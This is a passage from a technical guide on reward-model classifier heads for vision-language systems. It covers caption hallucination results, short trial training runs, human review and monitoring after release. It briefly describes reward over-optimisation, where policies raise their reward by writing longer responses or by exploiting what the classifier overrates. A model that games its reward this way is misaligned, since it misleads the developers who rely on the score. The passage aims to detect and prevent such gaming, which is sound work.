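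For captions, the team measured the share that mention an object missing from the image, using a metric called CHAIR. The heads trained on planted errors gave no improvement over the generator's most probable caption. The team then retrained the head of the 2B backbone on the policy's own mistakes. Automatic checks labelled the 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 3,462 new training pairs contained a good and a bad response to the same prompt. About 70% of the pairs came from questions and the rest from captions. The table shows the percentage of captions with a missing object on two sets of 500 prompts:

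| Selection from 16 captions | Set 1, 2B generator | Set 1, 8B generator | Set 2, 2B generator | Set 2, 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable caption, no selection | 34.6 | 37.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 |
| Head trained on planted errors (8B backbone) | 37.6 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 41.4 |
| Head retrained on the policy's mistakes | 31.2 | 33.2 | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| Perfect choice | 6.6 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 9.4 |

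On average, the retrained head lowered the rate by 5.1 points compared with no selection (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). Its accuracy was lower than that of the head it replaced, falling from 67.9% to 61.5% on VL-RewardBench and from 76.9% to 68.8% on the hallucination pairs, so a developer choosing by benchmark would have kept the older head, which was worse for this task.

The team measured the 5.1-point reduction on the same groups of responses that supplied the training pairs. A head trained without any pairs from the second set lowered the rate there by 4.1 points (interval 1.1 to 6.9), which is the better estimate for new prompts. CHAIR supplied both the caption labels and the final measure, so the result shows that captions mention fewer objects missing from the image, but not that they are better in general. Each result also comes from a single run, and the retrained head achieved only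 about a sixth of the improvement possible from always choosing the best response.

The retrained head didn't score lower on every benchmark. On the reasoning part of MMRB2, it scored 53.9%, compared with 53.3% for the old head. With a four-billion-parameter backbone, continuing to train the existing head instead of starting afresh raised the VL-RewardBench score from 68.0% to 69.0%. A head may therefore be able to learn from the policy's mistakes without losing general accuracy.

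The same method worked for generated images. On 160 difficult prompts, images selected by a retrained head on the 8B backbone passed an automatic check 5.4 percentage points more often than images chosen at random, though the interval is wide (0.5 to 10.3). As before, the check was the same kind that labelled the training pairs.

### A short training run and human review

If the score will serve as a reward, the developer should do a short training run before a full one, saving the policy at regular intervals and comparing the score with an independent measure of quality at each point. The warning sign is a score that keeps rising after quality has stopped improving, as in the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues.

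Response length is worth plotting separately during training. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* experiments, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length was much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition ended about 3% higher.

A control run shows how much of an improvement comes from the classifier. Li and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on pairs of its own responses. When a classifier head chose the pairs, the share of captions with a missing object fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. With random pairs it still fell to 41.2%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the head's choices. The head's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves less room for mistakes.

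People should then compare responses from the old and new policies without knowing which is which. With 400 prompts, the margin of error on the win rate is about five points, so a result of 55% is only just distinguishable from no change. Reporting the win rate separately for pairs of similar length shows whether people only prefer longer text. Reviewers should also read the 50 or so highest-scoring responses, since optimisation favours responses that the classifier overrates. A fault that recurs among them is a reason to stop, even if the average win rate is good.

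### Monitoring after release

After release, the responses, the prompts and what people want can all change while the classifier stays the same. The most informative routine check is therefore to test the classifier against new human judgements on a fresh sample of current prompts, each with two responses from the current policy. If accuracy was 72% on 1,000 pairs at release, accuracy on a later sample of 300 pairs would have to be about six points lower for the change to be clearly more than noise. Smaller monthly samples can still reveal a steady decline when combined.

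The classifier's accuracy on new pairs can fall without the classifier becoming less useful. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt may become more alike, and close pairs are harder to rank. To find the cause, the developer can ask annotators to judge some of the original test pairs again. If their new choices differ from the old ones, standards have changed. If the choices match, the difficulty lies in the new prompts or responses.

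Between human reviews, measurements that take little computation can help show where to look for problems. These include the average score, response length, the share of refusals, the distance of hidden states from those in the training data, and the rate at which a generative judge disagrees with the classifier on a small random sample. A sudden change in any of these does not prove a fault, but it is a good reason to hold the next human review sooner.

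Retraining is due in any of these situations:

- Accuracy on fresh pairs has clearly fallen, or is no longer better than the length-only model.
- The average score has risen since the last review, but people no longer prefer the newer responses.
- Reviewers keep finding the same fault in high-scoring responses.
- The product has moved to a new language, subject or group of users for which the classifier has no test results.
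- The backbone has changed, or the head reads the policy's own hidden states and the policy has had further training.

When the classifier is retrained, the new preference pairs should include the current policy's mistakes, particularly responses that the classifier scored highly but reviewers rejected. Some of the original pairs should stay in the training data, because a classifier trained only on recent mistakes may lose accuracy elsewhere. The developer also needs to set aside new prompts for testing, since the failures that led to the retraining are now part of the training data. The old classifier should remain available until its replacement passes the same tests, including a direct comparison of the two on the current policy's responses.
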